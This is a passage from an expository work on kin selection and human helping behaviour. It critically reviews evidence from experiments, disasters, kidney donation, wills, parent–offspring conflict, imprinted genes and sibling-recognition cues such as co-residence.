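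These trends include the trials in which people earned money for themselves, so selfishness could have produced part of them. In the first experiment, the difference between parents or siblings and relatives with a relatedness of 0.25 was significant only on a one-sided test. Participants did no less for cousins than for relatives with a relatedness of 0.25, and men did more for cousins. The second experiment is more convincing. People held on for a parent or sibling about as long as for themselves, so selfishness cannot explain much of its trend.

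Madsen and colleagues ran another experiment with Zulu participants in South Africa. The researchers had no electricity there, so they used a tripwire and a stopwatch instead of an infrared beam. Zulu kin terms distinguish a mother's sister from a father's sister, while English calls both "aunt". The researchers report that people in both cultures did more for closer relatives, but effort did not rise in a straight line with relatedness.

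The stakes were small, since 100 seconds of discomfort for a British student earned £2 for a relative in the first experiment and £3.50 in the second. The researchers could choose who got the money but could not control how the participant felt about that person, so a student may suffer longer for her sister than for her cousin because she likes her sister more.

### Fires, famine and kidneys

Real emergencies have much higher stakes, but researchers have far less control over them. In 1973 a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50 people. The psychologist Jonathan Sime studied survivors' accounts and found that families were more likely than groups of friends to get out together. This suggests that people look for their relatives before they leave. But families with small children may have been sitting closer together when the fire began, and a family group includes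 a husband and wife, who are unrelated. The finding also doesn't show whether anyone would have taken a greater risk for a son than for a nephew.

In the winter of 1846–47, snow trapped the 87 emigrants of the Donner Party on their way to California, and nearly half died. The anthropologist Donald Grayson found that people travelling with large families survived better than those with few or no relatives. Relatives may have shared food and nursed one another. However, many of those travelling alone were young men who did the heaviest work, and men were more likely than women to die in any case. Large families also tended to own more wagons and cattle. The group is too small to adjust for all these differences. Such cases are consistent with kin helping kin in a crisis, but they can't measure how help changes with *r*.

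Living kidney donation offers many more cases. Genetic relatives once made up the great majority of living kidney donors in the United States, but now make up fewer than half. Most other donors are spouses, friends and people who give to a stranger.

These shares do not directly measure willingness. Doctors used to prefer relatives because their tissue is more likely to match. A parent and child share one of the two sets of genes that matter most for matching, and full siblings have a one in four chance of sharing both. Spouses match no better than strangers. As anti-rejection drugs improved, matching mattered less and more spouses donated. Spouses probably did not suddenly become more willing, so medical matching must partly explain why relatives used to dominate.

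Who donates also depends on who is asked. A patient may find it easier to ask a wife or a brother than a cousin, and doctors have to turn away relatives who have inherited the same kidney disease. Records of who received a kidney can also be misleading about the donor's motive. If a woman's kidney is incompatible with her husband, she can give it to a stranger so that the stranger's partner will give one to him.

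Relatedness can't explain why some donors give to a stranger and ask for nothing in return, or why some people risk their lives for strangers. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014), rescuers who had received the Carnegie Hero Medal mostly described acting at once and thinking about the danger later. Medal counts can't show whether people rescue relatives more readily, because the fund that awards the medals excludes most rescues of close family.

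### Money given during life

Household surveys let researchers compare many kinds of relative at once. In *Evolutionary Influences on Assistance to Kin*, Cherlin (2023) used an American survey that had followed the same families for decades. From 1985 to 2019, respondents regularly reported whether anyone in their household had given money to support someone living elsewhere. About a third of people lived in households that had at some point given money to a child, grown or not, who lived elsewhere, and 18% lived in households that had given money to a parent.

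Cherlin was more interested in siblings, nephews and cousins, because social pressure to help them is weaker. The table gives the number of people, out of up to 37,925, whose household ever gave to each kind of relative. People have more cousins than siblings, so the last column shows this number divided by how many relatives of that kind a person would typically have if women averaged two children.

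| Relative | Average *r* in the survey | People whose household gave | Typical number of such relatives | Rate per relative (cousin = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling | 0.43 to 0.47 | 2,907 | 2 | 36 |
| Nephew or niece | 0.21 to 0.23 | 836 | 4 | 5 |
| Cousin | 0.125 or less | 320 | 8 | 1 |

The order is as predicted, and it was the same among Black, Hispanic and white Americans. The drop is much steeper than the 4:2:1 ratio of relatedness, but as with Dawkins's cake, the rule does not require help to be proportional to relatedness. The survey did not record how much people gave or how badly the recipient needed it. *Family ties* points out that without such details, a bias towards kin is not enough to demonstrate kin selection.

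Cherlin considers the gap between nephews and cousins the most telling result, since he could find no social explanation for it in earlier research. But social explanations are easy to think of. Most people first meet a nephew when he is a baby in their brother's or sister's house, and paying his rent also helps that brother or sister. Nephews and nieces also tend to be younger than cousins, so they are more likely to be short of money.

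Differences among relatives with the same *r* are a bigger problem for relatedness as an explanation. Children, parents and full siblings all have an *r* of 0.5, yet about 33% of people were in households that had given to a child, 18% to a parent and 8% to a sibling. Reproductive value can explain why children come before parents, but not why parents come before siblings, who are usually younger and more likely to have more children. Cherlin attributes much of the help given to parents to obligation. He also found that Black households gave more often to siblings, nephews and cousins than white households did. This difference must have social causes, because relatedness works the same way in every group.

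Anderson studied help within the home in 11,211 Black households in South Africa. In each household, he picked one child at random and calculated the other members' average relatedness to that child. Households with a higher average spent more on food, health care and clothing for children, even after allowing for household size and economic position. But a child with a low average is often living away from a parent, and that parent's absence may matter more than how closely the remaining members are related to the child.

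### What people leave in their wills

A will involves real money, and its author can't expect any favours in return after death. In a 1987 study, Martin Smith, Bradley Kish and Charles Crawford examined 1,000 wills from Vancouver, 552 by men and 448 by women. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, spouses and relatives received 92.3% of the property: about 37% went to spouses, 46% to relatives with an *r* of 0.5, 8% to relatives at 0.25 and less than 1% to relatives at 0.125. Webster's *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage* (2004) reports that Debra Judge and Sarah Hrdy found the same general pattern among relatives in more than 1,500 inheritances from Sacramento between 1890 and 1984.

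These totals depend partly on which relatives were still alive. A widow with three children and no surviving siblings adds to the children's share, regardless of how she felt about her siblings. In Vancouver, children received 38.6% of the property and siblings only 7.9%, although both are equally related to the person who died.

Reproductive value could explain that gap, because the siblings of someone who dies at 78 are mostly past having children. But a daughter of 50 won't have any more children either, while her son of 22 may have several. The same reasoning would seem to favour leaving the money to the grandson, yet all relatives at 0.25, including grandchildren, received only 8%. The explanation could still fit if the daughter spends the money on her son or leaves it to him, as she plausibly might, but then the will alone does not show whose reproduction the money is supposed to help.

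The law also favours children over siblings. In British Columbia, a spouse or child, including an adopted child, can contest a will that does not provide adequately for them, as the legal guide *Wills Variation Act Now S 60 WESA* explains. Anyone with a spouse or child who wanted to leave everything to a brother had to consider whether a court would allow it.

Webster examined another 74 British Columbian wills, from 1954, and compared what individual relatives got within each family. Relatedness made no clear difference overall. Among relatives outside the direct line of descent, a sibling got about 12% of the estate on average, and relatives with a relatedness of 0.25, such as nephews and aunts, got about 34%, though the sample was so small that this gap could be due to chance. Closer relatives seemed to get more only among direct ancestors and descendants.

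Webster also asked 133 American students to divide an imaginary lottery prize among their blood relatives. Closer relatives got much more. Among relatives with an *r* of 0.5, however, the students gave about 27% to each one in the direct line (at the students' age, these would mostly be parents) and 18% to each sibling. The recipient's age had no effect. If the students had been favouring reproductive value, even unconsciously, a teenage sister should have received more than a mother of 50. Gratitude seems a more likely reason why parents got more.

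### Why spouses inherit

A husband and wife usually have a relatedness of zero, but they are both related to their children. Dyble, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inclusive fitness for in-laws*, measured this common interest with a number, *s*, which replaces *r* in Hamilton's rule. It compares the helper's relatedness to the recipient's future children with the helper's relatedness to his or her own:

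*s* = (*r* to the recipient + *r* to the recipient's mate) / (1 + *r* to the helper's own mate)

A man's relatedness to his wife is 0, but her mate is the man himself, and his relatedness to himself is 1. If they have children only with each other, any additional child she has is also his, so *s* for helping her is (0 + 1) / (1 + 0) = 1.

The measure can differ by direction. A woman's *s* towards her brother's wife is 0.5, because the wife's children will be the woman's nephews and nieces. The wife's *s* towards her husband's sister is zero. Women should therefore do more for their brothers' wives than those wives do for them.

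But *s* applies to future children, and most widows who inherit are too old to have any. An evolutionary explanation of these bequests has to assume that the widow will pass the property on to the couple's existing children. This fits the pattern in Vancouver, where men tended to leave their estates to their wives and women more often divided theirs among other heirs. A widower is more likely to remarry, and might spend the money on a new wife and her children. Most husbands, though, may only be thinking that their wives will probably outlive them and need somewhere to live. Childless couples are the clearest problem for the theory. A man of 75 who leaves everything to his wife of 73 does nothing for his inclusive fitness unless she passes it on to his nephews.

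### Equal shares and stepchildren

Most studies of wills find that parents usually divide their estates equally among their children. In one sense this fits inclusive fitness theory, because a parent is equally related to each child. Equal shares are the best choice if each additional sum helps a child less than the last and all the children would benefit equally from the same amount.

Children's circumstances are rarely equal, however. One daughter may be 55 with no children and another 40 with four. Hamilton's rule would favour leaving more to the second, but many parents still leave them half each. Economists also have difficulty explaining equal shares. If parents want to do the most good, they should leave more to the poorer child, and if they are paying for care in old age, they should leave more to the child who provided it. One proposed explanation is that children treat their share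 as a sign of how much their parents loved them, so parents divide equally to avoid hurting anyone. People have also come to expect equal shares. *Disinheriting Adult Children* quotes a Canadian judge who wrote in 2003 that children could reasonably expect them unless the parent had given reasons for an unequal division.

Stepchildren make it easier to separate relatedness from family roles. *Unequal bequests* (Francesconi, Pollak and Tabasso, 2023) found that more than a third of older American parents with wills planned to treat their children unequally, counting stepchildren as children. This was 30 to 35 percentage points more common among parents with stepchildren than among those with only genetic children. The gap looks like a preference for genetic children, although stepchildren may also expect an inheritance from another parent, which would be a fair reason to leave them less.

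Two further results suggest that parents respond to something other than relatedness. Parents who had lost all contact with a genetic child were about as likely to plan unequal bequests as parents with stepchildren. The longer a stepparent had lived with a stepchild, the less likely an unequal will became, and in many cases the difference disappeared. But as with the stepfathers' bonds described earlier, fondness may cause a long stay as well as result from it.

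Adopted children are a better test, because usually neither adoptive parent is related to them. Francesconi and colleagues summarize Swedish estate records from 2002 to 2004, in which children with two adoptive parents received no less than the couple's genetic children. In families with both adopted and genetic children, the adopted ones overall received less than half as much, but this was because some were stepchildren whom a stepparent had adopted. Couples who adopted together had chosen the child and usually raised them from early childhood, which was apparently enough for them to be as generous without a genetic tie.

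Many people never make such a choice, and 38% of the Americans in the survey who died left no will. State law then gives a large share to the surviving spouse and divides the rest equally among genetic and legally adopted children. Stepchildren get nothing, even if the dead person loved them. Studies that count these estates as evidence about motives would therefore partly measure the effects of the law.

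### Closeness, obligation and reciprocity

People may help relatives simply because they feel close to them. Josephine Korchmaros and David Kenny tested this in 2001 by asking students which family members they would be most likely to save from death. They also measured emotional closeness, or how much the students trusted, cared about and enjoyed being with each person. According to Hames, emotional closeness and relatedness each predicted the students' choices, and students tended to feel closer to family members who were more closely related to them.

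Emotional closeness does not fully explain what people do for close kin. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) examined the time people spent travelling to see their relatives. People spent longer travelling to see parents, children and siblings than closeness could explain, but among more distant relatives, relatedness had no further effect after allowing for closeness. Oliver Curry, with Roberts and Dunbar, found a similar extra willingness to help close kin, including by donating a kidney, and called it a "kinship premium".

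The premium could be a direct response to kinship, or it could come from obligation. A son who finds his mother tiresome may still drive four hours to see her at Christmas. Obligation could explain why the premium stops at siblings, because people have much clearer obligations to parents and siblings than to cousins. Hamilton's rule gives no reason for it to stop there, but any premium for more distant relatives should be smaller and so harder to detect. Part of the effect may also come from imperfect measurement. Someone might give his brother and a friend the same score for closeness, although he has known his brother for thirty years and the friend for two.

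Reciprocity does not explain the extra help given to relatives well. In a survey of 300 women in Los Angeles, Essock-Vitale and McGuire found that help between friends was roughly balanced, while help between relatives often was not. Social norms could also produce this imbalance. Sahlins and later critics described by McNamara and Henrich (2016) argue that kinship rules direct help regardless of genes. If so, people may keep helping a brother who gives little back because their society expects it.

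A useful study would compare adoptive siblings with genetic siblings who feel equally close and grew up together for equally long. Both kinds of sibling would have the same family duties, so closeness or duty could not easily explain any greater willingness to give a kidney to a genetic sibling.

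## Conflict between parents and children and between siblings

Full siblings are related to each other by 0.5, but each is related to itself by 1. Hamilton's rule therefore favours helping a sibling in some circumstances and taking from a sibling in others. In 1974 Trivers pointed out that this also creates conflict between children and their parents, because a parent is equally related to each child. His theory of parent–offspring conflict predicts that children will tend to seek more care than their parents give, even in affectionate families.

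### When to stop nursing

Trivers's main example was weaning. Nursing helps a child survive, but it delays the mother's next baby and uses energy she could spend on that baby. Let *B* be the child's gain from another month of nursing and *C* the next child's loss. The mother is related to both by 0.5, so selection on her favours stopping when *B* falls below *C*. The nursing child is related to itself by 1 but to a full sibling by only 0.5, so selection on the child favours stopping only when *B* falls below half of *C*, or a quarter of *C* if the next baby will be a half-sibling.

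Suppose that each extra month of nursing lowers the next child's chance of surviving to adulthood by 0.4 percentage points and raises the nursing child's chance by 0.8 points at age one, with this gain halving every year. The mother does best to stop when the child is two. The child does best to stop at three if the next baby is a full sibling, and at four if it is a half-sibling. Mother and child both gain from nursing before age two and both lose from it after age four, so the theory predicts a limited period of conflict.

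Alexander thought that parents must win such conflicts. He argued that a gene for taking more than one's share could not spread, because a child with the gene would grow up to have children who carried it and did the same. Dawkins replied that the gene can spread despite this disadvantage. If the gene is rare, a mother with one copy passes it to about half of her children, who gain by taking from brothers and sisters without it, so the gene can spread even if she raises fewer children in total. Once every child carries it, none of them gets an unfair share, but families still raise fewer children.

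Toddlers often protest when their mothers stop nursing them, but they may protest at losing any comfort they are used to, so a tantrum at weaning is only weak support for the theory of parent–offspring conflict. Calm weaning would not refute the theory, because a mother who nurses until her child loses interest avoids any visible conflict. Crespi (2014), in *Medical, ethical and personal dimensions of parent–offspring conflicts*, describes a related proposal by the biologist David Haig that babies' suckling and sleep are part of a conflict over how soon the mother has another child. Frequent suckling delays ovulation, so a baby that wakes to feed also delays the birth of a competing sibling, though a hungry baby would wake even without this conflict.

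### Conflict in pregnancy

Pregnancy provides better evidence, because researchers can sometimes trace an effect to a particular hormone or gene. Haig (1993), in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, argued that genes active in the fetus are selected to take more from the mother than her own genes are selected to give. Cells from the embryo invade the lining of the womb and widen its arteries, which can then no longer constrict. As a result, the mother cannot reduce the nutrients in the blood reaching the placenta without also reducing the supply to her own organs, and the placenta can release hormones directly into her blood.

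Haig proposed that one of these hormones, human placental lactogen, makes the mother's body respond less to insulin. Her blood sugar would then stay high for longer after meals, giving the fetus more nourishment. Mothers counter the effect by producing extra insulin, and Haig argued that a woman who cannot produce enough develops gestational diabetes. He also proposed that a fetus can benefit from raising its mother's blood pressure, because more blood flows through the placenta when pressure rises in the rest of her circulation. Preeclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, might result when a poorly nourished fetus raises the pressure too far.

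Experiments on mice support the idea that the placenta alters the mother's metabolism. *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function of the imprinted Igf2 gene* (2023) reports that when a growth gene was deleted only in the placenta's hormone-producing cells, the mothers failed to develop the normal insulin resistance of pregnancy, and the fetuses were small and had low blood sugar. *Increased Placental Glucose Transport Rates in Pregnant Mice* (2011) found that when the same gene was disrupted in the part of the placenta that passes nutrients to the fetus, the mothers' blood sugar did not rise. The two results are compatible if placental hormones cause the change in the mother's metabolism.

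Neither experiment demonstrates a conflict, however. A mother's genes also benefit if her fetus is well fed, so she might do best to respond to the hormones. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to show that the fetus favours a larger supply than is best for the mother's lifetime reproduction, which is very hard to measure.

The placenta releases more placental lactogen into the mother's blood than any other protein hormone, yet babies who lacked the genes for it have been born without complications. Furness (2025), in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, argues that an arms race would produce large amounts of hormone with little effect, as fetuses evolved to release more and mothers evolved to respond less. But other hormones may do the same job when placental lactogen is missing.

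The conflict explanation of preeclampsia is still an interpretation. The condition affects an estimated 4.6% of women, and Bentley (2018), in *Editorial comment*, describes its physiology as poorly understood. Preeclampsia may instead be a side effect of the deep placenta that early brain growth requires, and such a placenta would benefit both mother and child. *Time from pre-eclampsia diagnosis to delivery affects future health prospects of children* (2017) objects that great apes get preeclampsia too.

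### Genes that act differently depending on the parent

The best evidence comes from imprinted genes. People usually have two working copies of a gene, one from each parent. But in about 120 human genes, only one copy is active, and which one depends on the parent it came from.

The chance that a sibling shares one of a child's genes can depend on which parent the gene came from. A gene that a child got from its mother has a 50% chance of being in each of her other children. A gene from its father has the same chance if he is also the other child's father, and normally no chance if he is not. (A half-sibling's relatedness of 0.25 is the average of 50% and zero.) If the mother's next baby has a different father, selection on the child's maternal genes still favours weaning when *B* falls below half of *C*, but the next baby's loss does not affect selection on the child's paternal genes. Since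 women sometimes have children by more than one man, genes active only when inherited from the father should tend to increase fetal growth, and genes active only when inherited from the mother should tend to restrain it.

Researchers have found this pattern in both mice and people. *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth* (2015) lists three paternally active genes whose deletion makes mouse fetuses grow too little, and three maternally active genes whose loss makes them grow too much. In people, *IGF2*, the human version of the growth gene in the mouse experiments, is normally active in the fetus only if it came from the father. *Hormonal Determinants of Growth and Weight Gain in the Human Fetus and Preterm Infant* (2023) reports that babies in whom both copies are active can have Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome and grow unusually large, while those in whom the father's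 copy is silent can have Silver–Russell syndrome and grow too little. Furness describes a second pair of disorders, involving chromosome 14, with the same contrast. A third pair fits less well, because too much maternal activity in one region of chromosome 15 often leads to a low birthweight, but too much paternal activity there does not seem to make babies large.

Relatedness predicts that two copies of a gene in the same baby can push its growth in opposite directions, and it predicts which copy pushes which way. A general rule of loving one's family would not lead anyone to expect this. The evidence supports Hamilton's account of selection, but a fetus has no motives, so it does not show what parents or children want.

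In *Associations between a fetal imprinted gene allele score and late pregnancy maternal glucose concentrations*, Petry, Mooslehner and colleagues (2017) looked for similar effects on human mothers. They compared DNA from 1,160 sets of mother, father and child with the mother's blood sugar an hour after a sugary drink. Two variants in and near *IGF2* were associated with higher blood sugar in the mother when the baby had inherited them from its father, but not from its mother. The father's genes are not in the mother's own cells, so they probably affect her through the baby.

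The effect is small and not yet well established. A score based on four variants explained 2% of the variation in mothers' blood sugar. Petry and colleagues had chosen these four because they had the strongest associations in the same families, and choosing variants this way tends to exaggerate the result. In a separate group of 1,367 participants, neither the score nor any single variant was significantly associated with blood sugar. Pooling all the data strengthened the evidence for the two paternal variants but did not support the two maternal ones.

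Furness extends the theory to the timing of birth, arguing that babies benefit from a slightly longer pregnancy than is best for their mothers. Among about 3.6 million single births in the United States in 2022, newborns were least likely to die if they weighed 3,500 to 3,700 grams, but the average weight was 3,272 grams. Mothers might have evolved to give birth before a baby reaches its own best weight, although illness can also make a baby small. Imprinting disorders do not clearly support this idea. Babies with too much activity from the father's genes tend to arrive early rather than late. Furness suggests that they grow too big to stay in the womb, but this explanation came after the fact. A large genetic study also linked 22 regions of the genome to the length of pregnancy, none of which is known to be imprinted.

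### New babies and new partners

Trivers's theory implies that a mother and child should disagree more when her next baby is only the child's half-sibling. *Mother-child conflict and sibling relatedness* (2010) tested this by following 236 young adolescents and their mothers. After parents separated, the arrival of a younger half-sibling was associated with more conflict between mother and child, after accounting for family size, social status and the mother's depression. The arrival of a stepfather did not explain the increase. However, a baby can change a household more than a stepfather does, and it may end a child's hopes that their parents will get back together. Either could cause resentment however closely the baby was related to the child.

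Parents and grown children may also disagree about partners. Suppose a woman could marry an attractive man who earns very little. The marriage would bring her the equivalent of one extra child, but her parents would have to support the couple, and her full siblings would have 1.5 fewer children in total as a result. Her gain of 1 exceeds 0.75, which is half of her siblings' loss, so the rule favours the marriage for her. Her parents are equally related to all their children, so for them the loss of 1.5 outweighs the gain of 1.

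Such a quarrel would be only weak evidence for the theory, though. Parents have an obvious reason to care less about a man's looks than their daughter does, since she is the one who would have a sexual relationship with him.

### Full and half-siblings

In a 2012 national survey in Finland, adults felt closer to full siblings than to half-siblings and saw them more often, but were also more likely to report conflict with full siblings. Hamilton's rule seems to predict that full siblings will be closer and quarrel less. The table gives the odds of reporting any conflict, adjusted for closeness, contact, age gaps and several other differences.

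| Sibling | *r* | Odds of conflict, younger adults (average age 36) | Odds of conflict, adults aged 62 to 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half, same mother | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.90 (no clear difference) |
| Half, same father | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Relatedness cannot explain the large gap between maternal and paternal half-siblings, because it is 0.25 for both. Finnish children usually stay with their mother after a separation, so maternal half-siblings have more often lived together, though the survey did not ask about this. Among the younger adults, each extra year of age between two siblings went with 13% lower odds of conflict. People who said that both parents had treated their children unequally had about three times the odds of conflict of those who said both had been fair.

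Full siblings may quarrel more because they compete for the same two parents. Half-siblings compete for only one, and after a divorce each can often turn to the parent they don't share for help. This is compatible with Hamilton's rule, in which relatedness affects how much a sibling's loss counts but not how often siblings want the same thing. It might also explain why the older Finns had about as much conflict with their mother's other children as with full siblings. They had probably more often gained half-siblings after one parent died and the other remarried, so they had no second parent to turn to. Testing this explanation would require data on what each parent gave.

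Smaller studies found the same pattern for conflict but not for closeness. In one group of British students, *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* (Khan, Brewer and Archer, 2020) found no difference in closeness after allowing for age gaps, but more conflict between full siblings than between half-siblings. In a second group, students had punched 56% of their full siblings and 31% of their half-siblings. The study did not allow for whether the siblings had lived together, so students may have had less opportunity to punch some half-siblings. The paper also cites evidence that children are more likely to be injured in homes with both full and half-siblings than in homes with full siblings only, so more serious harm may follow a different pattern.

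In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) asked 196 people whether they had shared a home with their siblings. Among siblings who had grown up apart, those who were more closely related had better relationships. Among siblings who had lived together, relatedness made no clear difference to the overall relationship, although full siblings remembered more conflict. But the analysis of shared homes included only 40 half-siblings and stepsiblings, too few to rule out a modest difference.

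Polygynous families, in which a man has several wives, avoid some of these problems because half-siblings can grow up in one household without a divorce. Jankowiak and Diderich (2000), in *Sibling Solidarity in a Polygamous Community in the USA*, studied a Mormon fundamentalist community that encourages children to treat all their father's children alike. Affection was still stronger between full siblings than between half-siblings. According to Gyuris and colleagues, people there were also more likely to attend full siblings' birthdays and weddings and to help them with money and childcare.

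This counts against the view that custom and a shared home are enough to create kinship. Holland could reply that full siblings were also raised by the same mother, while half-siblings had different ones. The result still suggests a limit to what norms can do, because the Mormon community's norm of equal treatment did not produce equal affection. Jones (2025) uses a mathematical game to model how socially enforced norms, as well as feelings, can influence how people treat siblings.

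None of these human studies tests Trivers's thresholds of a half and a quarter. Reed (1990) notes in *Trivers' Parent-Offspring Conflict Theory* that many critics called the original theory vague and untestable. To test the thresholds, researchers would have to measure one child's gain and another's loss in the same units and find the point at which each person stops giving or asking. Even a moderate error could reverse the conclusion. In the weaning example, the mother stops nursing when *B* equals *C*. If researchers mistakenly doubled their estimate of *C*, she would seem to stop when *B* was half of *C*, which is when a child expecting a full sibling would do best to stop.

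## How people tell who is kin

Children who treat full siblings differently from half-siblings need some way of telling them apart. Nobody can perceive genes, so people have to rely on what others tell them and on kinship cues, such as having grown up in the same home.

### Two cues for siblings

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed a model of how people identify their siblings. If a child sees its mother nursing and looking after a newborn, the baby is almost certainly a sibling. Only the elder of two siblings can use this cue, because the younger was not born when the elder was a baby. The younger has to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years the two live together under their parents' care.

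In the model, the brain combines these cues into one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person. That estimate affects both willingness to help the person and aversion to sex with them. Selection favours the aversion because the children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. For both helping and sexual aversion, the model predicts that years of living together should matter a great deal for younger siblings, and little or not at all for older siblings who have had the maternal cue.

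Lieberman and colleagues tested this on more than 600 people, mostly young adults. One group of 154 reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others ranked 19 offences, including sibling incest, by how wrong they were, or judged how disgusting they would find sexual contact with their own sibling. The table gives the correlation between each measure and years together before age 18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

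| Measure | Sibling pairs | Without the maternal cue | With the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours and kidney donation | 287 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Condemning sibling incest | 74 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 243 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 246 | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had the maternal cue were very willing to help a sibling no matter how long they had lived together. People without it were as willing only after living with the sibling for about 14 to 18 years.

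Two findings suggest that years together are not simply a sign of a stable or traditional family. People condemned incest more strongly the longer they had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex, whereas a traditional upbringing should have the same effect in both cases. Years together also did not predict how generous people were in general.

The researchers did not ask participants whether they had watched their mother care for a younger sibling as a baby. They assumed it of anyone who had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that the two had the same mother. This is a weakness because the measure of the cue then included a belief about kinship.

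### When cues and beliefs conflict

People with older stepsiblings or adoptive siblings know they are not genetically related to them, but may have lived with them for years. In this group, people who had lived with a sibling longer were more willing to help that sibling (a correlation of 0.38), and men who had done so were more disgusted by the idea of sex with that sibling (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues concluded that cues to kinship, such as years of living together, outweigh beliefs about who is related when the two conflict.

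These correlations come from only 22 and 16 sibling pairs, and neither would be significant on an ordinary two-sided test. Everyone in the comparison also believed the sibling was unrelated, so the result suggests that years together matter in addition to belief, but it can't show that they override it.

In the larger group of people with older siblings of all kinds, the evidence that cues matter more than belief is good for aversion to incest but poor for help. Years together predicted all three measures of aversion to incest even after allowing for what people believed about their relatedness, and belief predicted none of them after allowing for years together. Belief was the better predictor of help, with a correlation of 0.29 after allowing for years together. The correlation between years together and help was 0.12 after allowing for belief, which was not quite significant.

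### Later tests

In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) tested the altruism half of the model in six samples from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a farming village in Dominica. Among participants without the maternal cue, the correlation between years together and willingness to help was between 0.35 and 0.63 in five samples and 0.19 in Argentina, where it fell just short of significance. Among those with the cue, the correlation was not significant in any sample. The Argentine students answered only one question, and their average answer was 8.6 out of 9, which left little room for differences.

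One of the two Californian samples is probably not a new test, because it has the same range, average and spread of ages as the 2007 sample, nearly the same number of sibling pairs, and the same questions. The other five samples still make a good replication, although they all come from places with long European influence.

Half-siblings provide the most revealing comparison. The table combines what is probably the 2007 sample with the Belgian one. It shows willingness to help relative to the average, which is set at zero.

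| Sibling | *r* | Elder's willingness to help younger | Younger's willingness to help elder | Years the younger had lived with the elder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 14.4 |
| Half, same mother | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 10.2 |
| Half, same father | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.52 | 3.6 |
| Step | 0 | −0.56 | −0.84 | 2.3 |

Elder siblings were as willing to help maternal half-siblings as full siblings, even though half-siblings are half as closely related. They were not clearly more willing to help paternal half-siblings than stepsiblings. The second Californian sample and the Hawaiian one gave the same two results. The model predicts both results if the maternal cue shows that a baby is a sibling but not who its father is. Seeing one's own father with the baby seemed to make no difference, though few cases could test this.

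Holland could explain much of the table by saying that children of the same mother usually grow up together. It is harder for him to explain why elder siblings' willingness to help did not rise with years together, since a bond made by living together should strengthen with time. But elders were also more willing to help siblings much younger than themselves, whom they had lived with for the fewest years before turning 18. The effect of the age gap could therefore have cancelled out the effect of living together.

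Other tests of the model have given mixed results. Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri (2009), in *Biologically costly altruism depends on emotional closeness*, found that years together best predicted willingness to risk one's life for a sibling, while emotional closeness best predicted safer kinds of help. In Luo (2011), *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, men without the maternal cue had a stronger aversion to sibling incest if the sister was within about three years of them in age. That suggests that early childhood matters most, whereas Lieberman and colleagues had found that the total number of years usually mattered more than the age at which they began. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports that years with a same-sex sibling, but not with an opposite-sex sibling, predicted disgust and moral condemnation, the opposite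 of the 2007 result.

### Brides adopted as children

If people rely on cues, unrelated children who grow up together should come to feel like siblings. The Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. Two customs have served as natural experiments.

In northern Taiwan, some families used to adopt a young girl and bring her up with the son she would later marry. In the more prestigious kind of arranged marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared the two kinds in records of more than 14,000 marriages. According to *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009), couples who had grown up together had 20% fewer children and were 2.5 times as likely to divorce. The younger the girl was when adopted, the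 fewer children the couple had and the more likely they were to divorce, especially if she was adopted before the age of three.

Critics have offered other reasons for these unhappy marriages. Families often treated adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, so a wife might resent her husband. Neighbours also looked down on such marriages. Low prestige does not easily explain why the age at adoption mattered, but harsh treatment might, since a girl adopted as a baby had endured it for longer. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the children grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only when they were due to marry. If so, marrying meant breaking an incest taboo they had always accepted, and they may have been reacting to their earlier belief that they were siblings rather than to how long they had lived together.

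Shor and Simchai also point out that these couples had more than four children on average, so growing up together can't have stopped them from having sex. But their families had arranged the marriages and expected children, so the couples may have had sex without much desire. We can't tell from birth and divorce records whether they felt weak attraction or disgust.

### Children of the kibbutz

On Israeli collective farms, or kibbutzim, children used to live from birth in a communal house with a group of about 15 others of the same age. They saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 couples, or 0.5%, came from the same group, and none of these had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher calculated an expected share of about 4%.

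That expectation may be too high. John Hartung reanalysed the figures in 1985 and found that the number of marriages was close to what chance would produce, given how many other partners were available. Most of these young people met many others during army service. Women also often prefer somewhat older men, which made them less likely to marry boys their own age. Shepher believed that parents welcomed marriages within the group, but several other researchers found that kibbutzim discouraged romance between its members.

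Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim about their feelings toward the peers they grew up with. More than half had been attracted to at least one of these peers, and only two described any aversion. This refutes the idea that a shared childhood reliably produces disgust. The findings are still consistent with a weaker reduction in attraction, because each person had grown up with about six peers of the opposite sex, and Shor and Simchai did not compare attraction to them with attraction to outsiders.

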